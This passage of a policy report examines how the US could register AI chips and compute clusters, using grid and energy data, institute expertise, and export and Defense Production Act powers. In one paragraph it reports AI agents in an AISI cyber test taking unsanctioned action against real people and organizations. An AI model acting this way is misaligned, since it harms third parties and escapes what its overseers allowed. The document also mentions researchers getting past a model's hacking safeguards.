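The register could also help to distinguish data centers that have been built from those that are only planned. Developers announce many projects that they later shrink or abandon. According to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026), the US Department of Energy told FERC that continuously tracking whether a project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" would help to assign the cost of new power plants. A chip register needs this information to check where chips are. If a buyer names a data center that was never built as the destination for 10,000 chips, the chips must be somewhere else.

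### EIA's survey and the December law

EIA's proposed survey would reach much smaller sites. On November 27, 2026, EIA published a plan for Form EIA-872, an annual survey of every American data center with an information technology design capacity of at least 1 MW. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) summarizes the Federal Register notice. EIA expects about 1,400 respondents to spend roughly 8.7 hours each on the form, or 12,200 hours a year in total, at a combined cost of about $1.16 million. A chip registry would need more frequent and detailed reports, but the estimate suggests that surveying data centers once a year is cheap.

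The survey would collect data on energy consumption and on "energy-related physical and operational characteristics". The notice does not list the questions or state whether companies must answer. Public comments close on January 26, 2027, and EIA plans to run the survey later that year to collect data for 2026. If an operator installed a cluster in January 2026 and moved it that November, EIA might first record it in 2027, at its old address.

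The three pilot studies EIA launched in March 2026 give a better idea of what the form might contain. They covered Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia with Washington, DC. EIA identified 196 companies with data centers in those areas and planned to ask each about at least one site. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, cooling systems and "server metrics". If EIA kept the server questions and asked specifically about AI chips, it would collect the chip quantities a registry would record, but not the serial numbers or the owner.

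The pilots were voluntary, EIA (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter. EIA also reportedly told Warren and Senator Josh Hawley that it planned to follow the pilots with a mandatory national survey (TechRepublic, *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands*). Before starting the survey, EIA needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which takes months (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

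Congress has since added a second source of data. It passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 1 (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*), and President Trump signed it on December 3 (White House, 2026, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*). The act requires EIA to add computational load sites to Form 861, according to 商傳媒. EIA already uses that form to collect annual sales figures from utilities. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) likewise explains that utilities would have to separately report the electricity they sell to data centers.

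The two forms would provide independent records of the same consumption, one from the buyer and one from the seller. If data centers in Ohio reported using 10 terawatt-hours and utilities reported selling them 13, EIA would know that some sites had failed to respond or had understated their use. EIA could check individual sites this way only if utilities reported sales to each one, but Form 861 has traditionally collected totals for each class of customer.

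The act also changes what companies gain or lose by being identified as a data center. EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) reports that eligible computing customers, including cryptocurrency mines, must pay all the transmission costs assigned to them, and that FERC has 90 days to propose rules. Utilities will have a financial reason to identify which customers are data centers, and some operators will have a reason to keep a site just under whatever size makes it eligible.

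### From megawatts to chips

To use any of these records in a chip registry, the holder must convert power into a number of chips. The basic formula is:

N = P / (f × p)

*N* is the number of chips and *P* is the site's total power. The overhead factor, *f*, is *P* divided by the power of the computing equipment, and it accounts for cooling and electrical losses. The power per chip, *p*, includes the chip's share of server and network power.

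An H100 chip alone is rated at up to 700 watts. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or nearly 1.3 kW per chip. Adding each chip's share of the networking equipment brings this to around 1.4 kW. The same calculation gives about 2 kW for the newer B200. An overhead factor of 1.2 is reasonable for a modern data center, since the most efficient sites are near 1.1 and older ones can exceed 1.5.

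A site at NERC's 50 MW threshold could power about 30,000 H100s (50,000 kW / (1.2 × 1.4 kW)). At 2 kW per chip, the number falls to about 21,000. The table applies the same figures to the other thresholds, except that EIA's row leaves out the 1.2 overhead factor because its threshold covers only the computing equipment.

| Threshold | Where it applies | Chips at 1.4 kW (H100) | Chips at 2 kW (B200) |
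|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | EIA's proposed survey | 700 | 500 |
| 20 MW | NERC's April draft | 12,000 | 8,300 |
| 50 MW | NERC's August draft, PJM's register | 30,000 | 21,000 |
| 75 MW | Texas | 45,000 | 31,000 |

The specimen cluster in Dayton would need about 6.9 MW by this method. (The earlier figure of 4 MW used a rougher ratio.) It would be too small for NERC's and PJM's registers and the Texas rule, unless it shared a site with much larger halls. Only EIA's survey would cover it. The energy thresholds are all far above the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s and their share of the equipment need about 22 kW, and a utility would have no reason to notice them.

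The energy thresholds are closer to the power needs of the largest clusters. The reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would have covered clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. The power such a cluster needs depends on the chip and the numerical precision, because H100s and B200s perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers.

| Chip and precision | Chips needed for 10²⁰ operations per second | Site power |
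|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 100,000 | 168 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 50,000 | 84 MW |
| B200, 16-bit | 44,000 | 107 MW |
| B200, 8-bit | 22,000 | 53 MW |

A 50 MW threshold would catch all four clusters, but the last one only barely, and the Texas threshold would miss that one. With chips twice as fast as the B200 that use the same power, the 8-bit cluster would need only about 27 MW, well below NERC's threshold. As chips become more efficient, a fixed limit in megawatts misses larger clusters, so a registry holder that relied on one would have to lower it regularly. A grid regulator has no reason to do so, because 50 MW has the same effect on the grid whichever chips use it.

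### Where the estimate goes wrong

The formula assumes that all the computing equipment at a site is AI chips of one known type, running at full power on grid electricity, but any part of that assumption can be wrong.

Many large data centers mostly contain ordinary cloud servers, which store files and run websites. If AI servers use only 30 percent of the electricity that goes to computing at a 50 MW site, the site holds about 9,000 H100s rather than the 30,000 a regulator would estimate from total power use. The regulator could multiply that estimate by the AI share, but only the operator knows the share, and it can change whenever the operator replaces a row of racks.

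Cryptocurrency mines can be harder to tell apart from AI data centers. They too can run large numbers of processors around the clock, and both NERC's definition and the December law group them with data centers. Bitcoin miners use specialized chips that can't train AI models, so a register should count zero AI chips at a 50 MW Bitcoin mine. But some mining companies have converted sites to AI computing, and the grid connection can stay the same when they do.

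Detailed meter readings might help an energy regulator identify sites that train AI models. The chips in a large training run tend to work in step, so their power draw can rise and fall sharply within seconds, whereas demand from ordinary cloud servers changes more gradually. But operators can smooth out these swings with batteries or software, and grid engineers encourage them to, so a steady load would not prove that a site wasn't being used for AI training.

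Idle chips can make a regulator's estimate too high or too low, depending on which power figure it has. A site's load factor is its average power divided by its maximum. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) gives the examples of a 200 MW cloud data center with a load factor of 50 percent and a 125 MW AI training center with a load factor of 80 percent. Both average 100 MW, so they would report the same annual electricity use. The formula gives about 60,000 H100s for that average, but the training center could hold about 74,000 and the cloud data center might have hardly any. Chips still in their boxes use no power, so they don't affect this estimate. The capacity of a site's connection can also mislead, since an operator may reserve 200 MW years before it fills the building.

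The government's own estimates of data-center electricity use are sensitive to the same uncertainty. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate electricity use from equipment shipments, the reverse of the calculation a registry holder would need. Their reference case for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours. The estimate rose to 664 when they assumed that more specialized graphics chips would be installed, and to 782 when they assumed higher idle power and utilization for AI servers. The two changes in assumptions are not equally large, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it implies that a regulator could easily mistake heavier use of chips for an increase in their number.

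On-site generation can hide a data center's consumption from the grid. According to the National Law Review, PJM's earlier rules let network customers subtract any amount of load supplied by a generator at the same location. A 200 MW data center with a 180 MW gas plant on site could therefore have counted as 20 MW when PJM calculated transmission charges. FERC has since accepted a 50 MW threshold for this practice, not counting backup generators. A site with no grid connection would fall outside NERC's definition, however many chips it had. EIA's survey could still cover it because EIA surveys data centers rather than grid connections.

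Finally, a developer can spread one training run over several sites. Two 40 MW data centers linked by fast fiber could together hold about 48,000 H100s, but neither would have to register with NERC, which counts each location separately. BIS's November rule counts linked sites as one. A power threshold can also capture sites unnecessarily, since a 300 MW campus may house a dozen unrelated customers, none of whom has a cluster large enough to concern a training regulator.

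### Checking what operators declare

These errors make power use a poor way to count chips from scratch. It works better for checking a declared count, because the registry holder then knows the chip type and the operator has to explain any mismatch.

Suppose Brightwater declares 4,096 H100s and has no generator of its own, and its meter never shows more than 3 MW. The chips would need almost 7 MW at full power, so either many are idle or some are missing. If the meter shows 14 MW, the building is drawing enough extra power to run about 4,200 more H100s. Brightwater might be using that power for ordinary servers, and an inspector could check this in an afternoon.

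The same test could expose front companies like the one alleged in the Supermicro case, because a utility could look up the power connection at the declared address. But most smuggling runs through other countries, where a foreign utility owns the meter, so a US registry holder would need help from the local regulator or the buyer.

On a national scale, the holder could compare the register with total consumption. If the registered chips added up to 30 million H100s in use, they would need about 50 gigawatts. That is more than the 42 gigawatts of active data-center load in NERC's figures, so the register would have to contain errors, such as duplicate entries or chips that had left the country. For a finer comparison, the holder would need measurements of how much electricity AI servers use. The model by Smith and colleagues could not provide these because it is itself built on equipment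 shipments. EIA could begin to collect them in 2027 if it keeps the server questions from its pilots.

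## What AI safety institutes add in technical expertise

Licensing files and power records can supply some of the register's data, but someone must first decide what belongs in it. That takes at least five technical judgments: which new chips count, when separate data halls form one cluster, how to compare chips of different designs, what size of cluster matters, and whether an operator's account of its use is plausible. AI safety institutes know more about AI models than most of government does, so the case for giving one of them the register depends on how many of these judgments need that knowledge.

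### Which new chips count

Chip makers release new products every year and design some of them to fall just outside a legal definition. In October 2022, BIS defined controlled chips by their speed and by how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, which had slower connections but trained models at about the same speed. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test, which brought both chips under control. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, about half the main threshold.

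Any chip engineer could have seen that the H800 complied with the 2022 rule. Predicting how much its slower connections would hold back training was harder. The slower connections turned out not to matter very much, since the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. To foresee that, BIS would have needed advice from people who train large models.

### When separate halls form one cluster

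Suppose Brightwater has 4,096 H100s in Dayton and another 4,096 in a building 30 kilometers away, connected by optical fiber. BIS's November rule would count the two buildings as one data center, while NERC would count them as two sites. The 2023 executive order on AI would also have counted two clusters, because it required a cluster's machines to be in a single data center, with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. The reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 raised that threshold to 300 gigabits per second.

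The buildings can work as one cluster only if they exchange data quickly enough. In the simplest arrangement, each building works on half of the training data and, after every step, sends the other a correction for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). For a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that is 800 gigabytes, or 6,400 gigabits. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes connections of at least 400 gigabits per second as standard in modern data centers. Over one 400-gigabit connection, the exchange would take 16 seconds. The 8,192 chips would need about 12 seconds for the calculations in a typical step, so they would spend more than half their time waiting. With ten connections, the exchange would take 1.6 seconds, and the buildings would be one cluster for most purposes.

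A rule based only on the speed of each connection can't distinguish these two cases. Developers can also have the buildings exchange corrections less often, so a slower link is enough. *PowerScale* (2026) describes a system that spreads a training run over several data centers, groups nearby sites on fast regional links, and can regroup them during the run as conditions change. A registry that operators update twice a year could not track these changes as they happen.

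It would be more practical to register each building separately and add a field for the capacity of the links between them. The register's holder could then apply the current definition of a cluster, or a later one, without asking for the data again. A network engineer could design that field without knowing much about AI models.

### How to compare chips of different designs

To add up different chips, the register's holder needs a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, but how many H100s a chip is equivalent to depends on what it is used for. Training speed depends mostly on how fast a chip calculates. Running a finished model is often limited by memory speed, because the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory.

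| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | H100-equivalents by TPP | H100-equivalents by memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

A company with 10,000 H20s has the equivalent of 1,500 H100s by calculating speed and 12,000 by memory bandwidth. The amount of memory also matters, and Rahman recommends that governments base cluster registration on calculating speed, total memory or both.

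Chip makers' published figures are hard to compare because makers may quote speeds for different number formats or assume shortcuts that few users can take. A laboratory could settle many disputes by running the same task on each chip under the same conditions. This work is metrology, the science of measurement, and it requires different skills from testing whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon.

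### What size of cluster matters

Several laws and proposals regulate models according to the number of operations used to train them. The number of chips needed to reach a threshold is:

N = C / (r × u × t)

*C* is the threshold, *r* the peak speed of each chip, *u* the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, and *t* the running time. The table assumes H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent of peak. The European, Californian and draft treaty thresholds come from Rahman. The last row also includes the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

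| Threshold (operations) | Where it appears | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | The 2025 draft treaty's ban on training | 320 |
| 10²⁵ | The European Union's AI Act | 3,200 |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 and the Great American draft | 32,000 |

The example cluster of 4,096 H100s could pass the European threshold in 90 days but would need nearly two years to reach the American ones. A registry would therefore have to include the cluster to support the EU's law, but might not need to include it to support California's.

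Running finished models also matters, as well as training them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. A cluster too small to train a leading model might therefore still be large enough to produce dangerous results with a finished one. The size needed depends on the model, and only testing can determine it.

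### Whether a reported use is plausible

Training a model takes roughly 6 × *P* × *D* operations, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Suppose Brightwater reports that its cluster spent 90 days training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40 percent of peak speed, the cluster's 4,096 H100s would finish in about 45 days, so the register's holder would want to know what the chips were used for during the other 45. At 20 percent, training would take about 89 days, which is consistent with the report.

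An accountant could do the subtraction but would not know whether to believe the 20 percent utilization figure. Meta reported utilization of 38 to 43 percent when it trained Llama 3.1, its largest model at the time, on up to 16,384 H100s. Twenty percent would be poor, though an inexperienced team might well do no better. Someone who had trained large models would know to check the figure by asking for records of crashes and restarts.

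### What the institutes do

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research. CAISSI mainly tests models. It reaches voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assesses foreign models, and helps write voluntary standards. NIST's list of the center's duties does not mention chips or clusters.

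In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and developers often gave it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. It also works on evaluation methods, and argues in one publication that evaluators should choose an explicit statistical model when they analyze test results. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a user gains from an AI system.

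The center is small for this workload. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The story also reports that the center has no permanent leader, that its officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House, and that it has stopped publishing its research. The draft on uplift suggests that it has not stopped publishing entirely.

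AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It also tests models before release, and it studies safeguards, whether models behave as intended, and how people can keep control of them. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023 and had shared the results mostly with government and AI companies. The two institutes also work together, for example to assess the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Neither can compel a company to cooperate.

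This work is most relevant to deciding how large a cluster must be to matter, since the institutes can measure what a model does with a given amount of computing power. They could probably also help to judge reported uses. AISI's scientific leaders previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so its staff should know what a normal training run looks like. But that knowledge comes from earlier jobs, and the institute could lose it if those people left.

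For the remaining judgments, the institutes would have to hire experts or consult outside ones. Deciding whether a new chip counts mostly requires hardware engineering, and assessing the link between two buildings requires networking expertise. The UK government's call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, invited responses from makers of accelerators and networking equipment, the semiconductor industry, and specialists in verification. Governments routinely consult industry, so this is only weak evidence that the institutes lack such expertise, but it does indicate where much of it is.

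NIST itself has a long history in measurement science. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill directing NIST as a whole, not CAISSI, to improve how data centers measure and report their energy and water use. If Congress wanted a standard test for comparing AI chips, it could assign that work to NIST as a whole too.

### What BIS and NERC know

BIS is better equipped than either institute to decide which chips a register should cover. Its engineers classify products for export, and a company that is unsure about a chip can ask for a formal ruling. The bureau also has technical advisory committees, including one for information systems, whose members come largely from industry. They know which designs are coming and can warn BIS that a definition is unworkable. Their employers sell the chips, so BIS has reason to check their advice on where to set a limit. BIS's weakness,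 which the H800 exposed, is that it can know a chip's specifications without knowing what a skilled team can train with it.

NERC's expertise is narrower. Its engineers model how large loads behave, for example how quickly a data center's demand falls when the voltage dips. They could help judge whether a declared cluster fits a site's power supply, or whether a change in demand looks like a training run or a fault. Their work does not normally require them to know how an H20 chip compares with an H100.

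### The bills to establish the US center in law

CAISSI has no statute of its own, and the Secretary of Commerce can rename or reorganize it, as Howard Lutnick did in June 2025. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 18, has advanced furthest of the bills that would change this. It would establish the center within NIST for five years as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

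The bill would give the center 180 days to define a "covered frontier system" by its capabilities, and would let it update the definition as it saw fit. The center could also support voluntary standards for data center security and for security features built into hardware. As introduced, the bill does not ask the center to keep a record of chips or clusters, and it rules out regulatory and enforcement powers. If a developer gave the center information, no government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities, so a regulator could not act on even a full inventory volunteered by Brightwater.

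The committee approved the bill 29–0 on June 25, with a substitute text that it said made conforming and technical changes. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year, which Obernolte called "insufficient". He proposed $100 million and the removal of a cap on expert hires, set at 15 in the introduced bill, but withdrew both amendments because the right numbers were not yet clear. In mid-September, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. The House does not appear to have voted on this bill since.

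The Great American draft, which was still a discussion draft in June, would also put the center into law as part of a much broader package. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a separate bill from July that adopts the draft's proposals for audits and transparency reports for frontier developers.

### Does the body that sets thresholds need to keep the register?

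The argument for having an institute hold the register is that thresholds go out of date quickly and only a body that tests models can reset them.

The claim that computing thresholds go out of date quickly is well supported, and a number that Congress wrote into law could be outdated before the first reports arrived. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and did better on most standard tests with about a sixth of the computing power. Rahman gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3 and an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. GPT-5's estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations are below the American thresholds of 10²⁶, although it was among the world's strongest models when OpenAI released it. In 2026 AISI found that leading models with freely downloadable weights matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

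A testing body may not be the only one that can reset the thresholds. Tests show what a model can do, but setting a threshold also requires knowing how much computing power went into the model, which developers often keep secret. An institute can ask for the figure under its agreements, but the estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from Epoch AI, which is not a government body. BIS has revised its chip thresholds several times without running a model-testing program. An institute with early access to models is probably the best adviser on what size of cluster matters, but other bodies could also advise, though less well.

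The conclusion doesn't follow even if both claims are true. Changing a threshold requires an institute to publish a new number and the evidence for it, but keeping the register would require it to process updates on millions of chips, follow up on late reports and correct serial numbers. Testing models is poor preparation for that. American drug law similarly has the Department of Health and Human Services evaluate the science on a drug, while the Drug Enforcement Administration decides on controls and registers the companies and doctors who handle it. The AI Security and Innovation Act would likewise let the center define frontier systems without giving it a register of them.

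A better argument for combining the jobs is that a separate holder might ignore the institute's advice or act on it too late. BIS took about seven months to put export controls on the H800. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the holder to adopt a recommended threshold within, say, 60 days or publish its reasons for refusing. The institute would also need access to the register's entries to tell how many clusters a new threshold would add. If a threshold were lowered, the holder would have to find operators who had never filed a report, which is easier for a body that already deals with chip sellers or utilities.

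Security is another reason to keep the register separate from model testing. Institutes run models that are good at hacking, and in 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. It has since changed its security arrangements. An institute that also held the locations of a country's AI chips would need to store that data on systems its test agents could not reach.

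## Which body can compel reports and punish false ones

Some operators will not want to register their chips, and others will file false reports. The agency that holds the register therefore needs four powers, which are to demand reports, check them, penalize false ones, and apply its rules to conduct abroad. Congress usually grants such powers for a stated purpose, so an agency that can search a chip exporter's files may have no authority to demand information from a data center.

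False reports are easier to punish than missing ones. Anyone who knowingly makes a material false statement to a federal agency faces up to five years in prison, even if they answered voluntarily. The Justice Department could therefore prosecute Brightwater for giving a false chip count to BIS, EIA or CAISSI. But failing to report is an offense only if a law required the report, and the candidates differ greatly in what they can require. BIS appears twice in the table because it works under two laws.

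| Body and law | Whom it can require to report | How it can check | Maximum penalty | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, Export Control Reform Act | Anyone involved in an export or a later transfer abroad | Subpoenas, inspections, end-use checks | Criminal: 20 years and $1 million. Civil: $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | Foreign companies that handle controlled chips |
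| BIS, Defense Production Act | Any person, if the act's purposes call for it | Subpoenas, sworn testimony, inspection of premises | One year and $10,000 | Probably only American companies and their branches |
| FERC and NERC, section 215 of the Federal Power Act | Users, owners and operators of the bulk power system | Audits and site visits | About $1.58 million per violation per day | None |
| EIA, Federal Energy Administration Act | Major energy consumers | Inspection of premises and records | Low five figures per violation | None |
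| CAISSI, no statute | Nobody | Whatever a company allows | None | None |

The civil maximum of $374,474 comes from the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. Agencies normally raise these amounts every year. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) explains that a government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from publishing the October 2025 price data needed to calculate the increase, so the 2025 amounts still apply.

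### What export law covers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute behind BIS's chip rules. It covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers (changes of user or use within a foreign country), so the rules still apply after a chip leaves the United States. A Malaysian reseller with no American office needs a US license to sell H100s to a buyer in Shanghai, and giving a false name on the application is an offense. Failing to keep required records or reports is also an offense, according to PolicyRisk's *§4819 Penalties*, a summary of the act's penalty section.

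The civil penalties can be large because they rise with the value of the sale. For a sale of 1,000 H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, the maximum would be $60 million. BIS can also cut a foreign company off from goods under American export controls, which a cloud company that needs new chips every year might fear more than a fine.

BIS's main difficulty abroad is practical. Its officers have no police powers in Malaysia and need the host government's cooperation to visit a site, and a company with no American assets can ignore a subpoena. BIS can then blacklist the company, but S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the bureau had not blacklisted anyone since the previous October. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, no pause had lasted that long since 2008. At the time, BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

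Inside the United States, the problem is the law itself, because all three kinds of transaction involve a foreign country and Corvid's sale to Alder Leasing did not. The one exception is known as a deemed export. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Chip designs count as technology, but a finished chip in a rack does not, so Brightwater can let a Canadian engineer replace one without a license. The Chip Security Act would not close this gap because it focuses on chips sent abroad.

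BIS has some indirect leverage over domestic records. It already asks companies applying for H200 licenses to report their total American shipments, and it could ask for the customers' names as well. But this only works on sellers that want a license.

### The 2023 order on computing clusters

The United States has come closest to a compulsory register of domestic clusters with a reporting requirement that did not rely on export law. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a fast-networked cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second to report its existence, location and total computing power.

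The Commerce Department's legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry to meet national defense needs. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to inspect premises and property, and to take sworn testimony. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the department, which passed it on to BIS.

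On January 26, 2024, BIS used the power to send a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing powerful AI models or planning to. It proposed a rule for regular reports only that September, in a notice in the Federal Register (2024). A company planning a large cluster or training run would have had to notify BIS by email each quarter and include anything planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to any follow-up. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

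BIS estimated that the rule would apply to at most 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Brightwater's cluster would have been far too small for the rule to apply. The rule would have covered American companies' foreign branches, so it might have applied to a large cluster in Norway, but apparently not if a Norwegian subsidiary owned it.

The proposal would have provided little information for a chip register. All the specific topics that BIS listed for its questions concerned AI models, such as who held a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and how the model had performed in safety tests. BIS could have added questions about chips, and the executive order required it to collect each cluster's location and computing power. But the proposed rule did not ask for chip models, serial numbers or transfers.

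BIS also tied its justification to defense. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and signals equipment were adopting AI, so the government needed to know who could build advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure. That is a reasonable argument for surveying the largest companies, but a weaker one for recording every resale of a server. Critics of the order argued that Congress had not intended a law about military supply to be used to supervise a civilian industry. No court appears to have decided whether the reporting duty was lawful.

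President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. BIS does not seem to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. The revocation ended the instruction to collect the reports, but BIS kept the underlying power and still runs surveys of this kind. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturers about obstacles to industrial 3D printing. BIS could send a similar survey to data centers without a new law.

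It may not be able to do so for long, because most of the act, including section 705, is temporary. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that Congress moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026. The next stopgap extension changed the date to December 11, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's text, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The president signed that extension on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

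A House bill would renew the Defense Production Act until September 30, 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate as of August. The act could realistically lapse. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the last 40 years, including one in October and November 2025.

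### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export law much more forcefully. Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter followed a warning that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

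BIS used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company that it needs a license, effective immediately and without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular customers in China, but had never issued one this broad. Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a provision on interim controls for emerging technologies, which the department had never used, according to an expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The second was a rule against supplying military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

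Lawyers doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user gets answers but never receives the model. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control. The House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it.

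The department's best reply may be that a foreign company could use a model's answers to train a copy of it, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet BIS's rules on deemed exports exclude that version. If the possibility of laborious copying does not bring software under those rules, it is hard to see why it should bring a model under them.

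Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic, calling the legal framework plausible on its face. A model's weights are clearly technology, and some of its answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might be too. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them alone would affect only the company's foreign staff. The answers could justify a total ban only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

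Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also asked in a letter whether the department had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the law requires before it identifies an emerging technology (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had been necessary, S&P Global reported.

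An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The Commerce Department withdrew the export controls a week later (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026), so the main legal question remained open.

Anthropic obeyed the letter within hours, before any judge had considered it. BIS's practical power over a company with foreign customers or staff is therefore greater than its clear legal power. But BIS could use the letter only to require a license for dealings with foreigners, not to make Anthropic count its chips.

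BIS could try to combine the two by telling Brightwater that renting chips to a customer in Toronto requires a license, then granting the license on condition that Brightwater register its cluster. This would raise the same doubts about remote access, and a company that expected to file reports indefinitely would have more reason to go to court than one that hoped to settle in a few weeks. The November 2026 chip rule is easier to defend legally because it attaches the license requirement to hardware abroad.

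### Section 215 and the users of the grid

Energy regulators don't need a foreign connection. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, gives FERC jurisdiction over all users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, meaning the high-voltage network and the generation that keeps it stable. FERC can send a NERC standard back or order a new one, as it did for data centers in July. Once FERC approves a standard, compliance is mandatory, and FERC or NERC can penalize violations.

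NERC can also register a company over its objection. The company can appeal, ultimately to FERC, but has to comply in the meantime. FERC's regulations require users of the system to hand over the information needed to carry out section 215, and NERC's regional partners audit those users. Of all the candidates' powers, these look most like what a registry holder would need.

Whether FERC's powers extend to data centers is partly a dispute over federal and state jurisdiction. The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and leaves retail sales and local distribution to the states. A data center that buys power for its own use is a retail customer. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider changing how large loads connect to the transmission system. The Energy Department argued that a direct connection to an interstate line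 is a federal matter even if the customer buys its power at retail. State regulators objected that connecting retail customers has always been their job. A year later, FERC cited the states' jurisdiction when it rejected PJM's plan for emergency power cuts.

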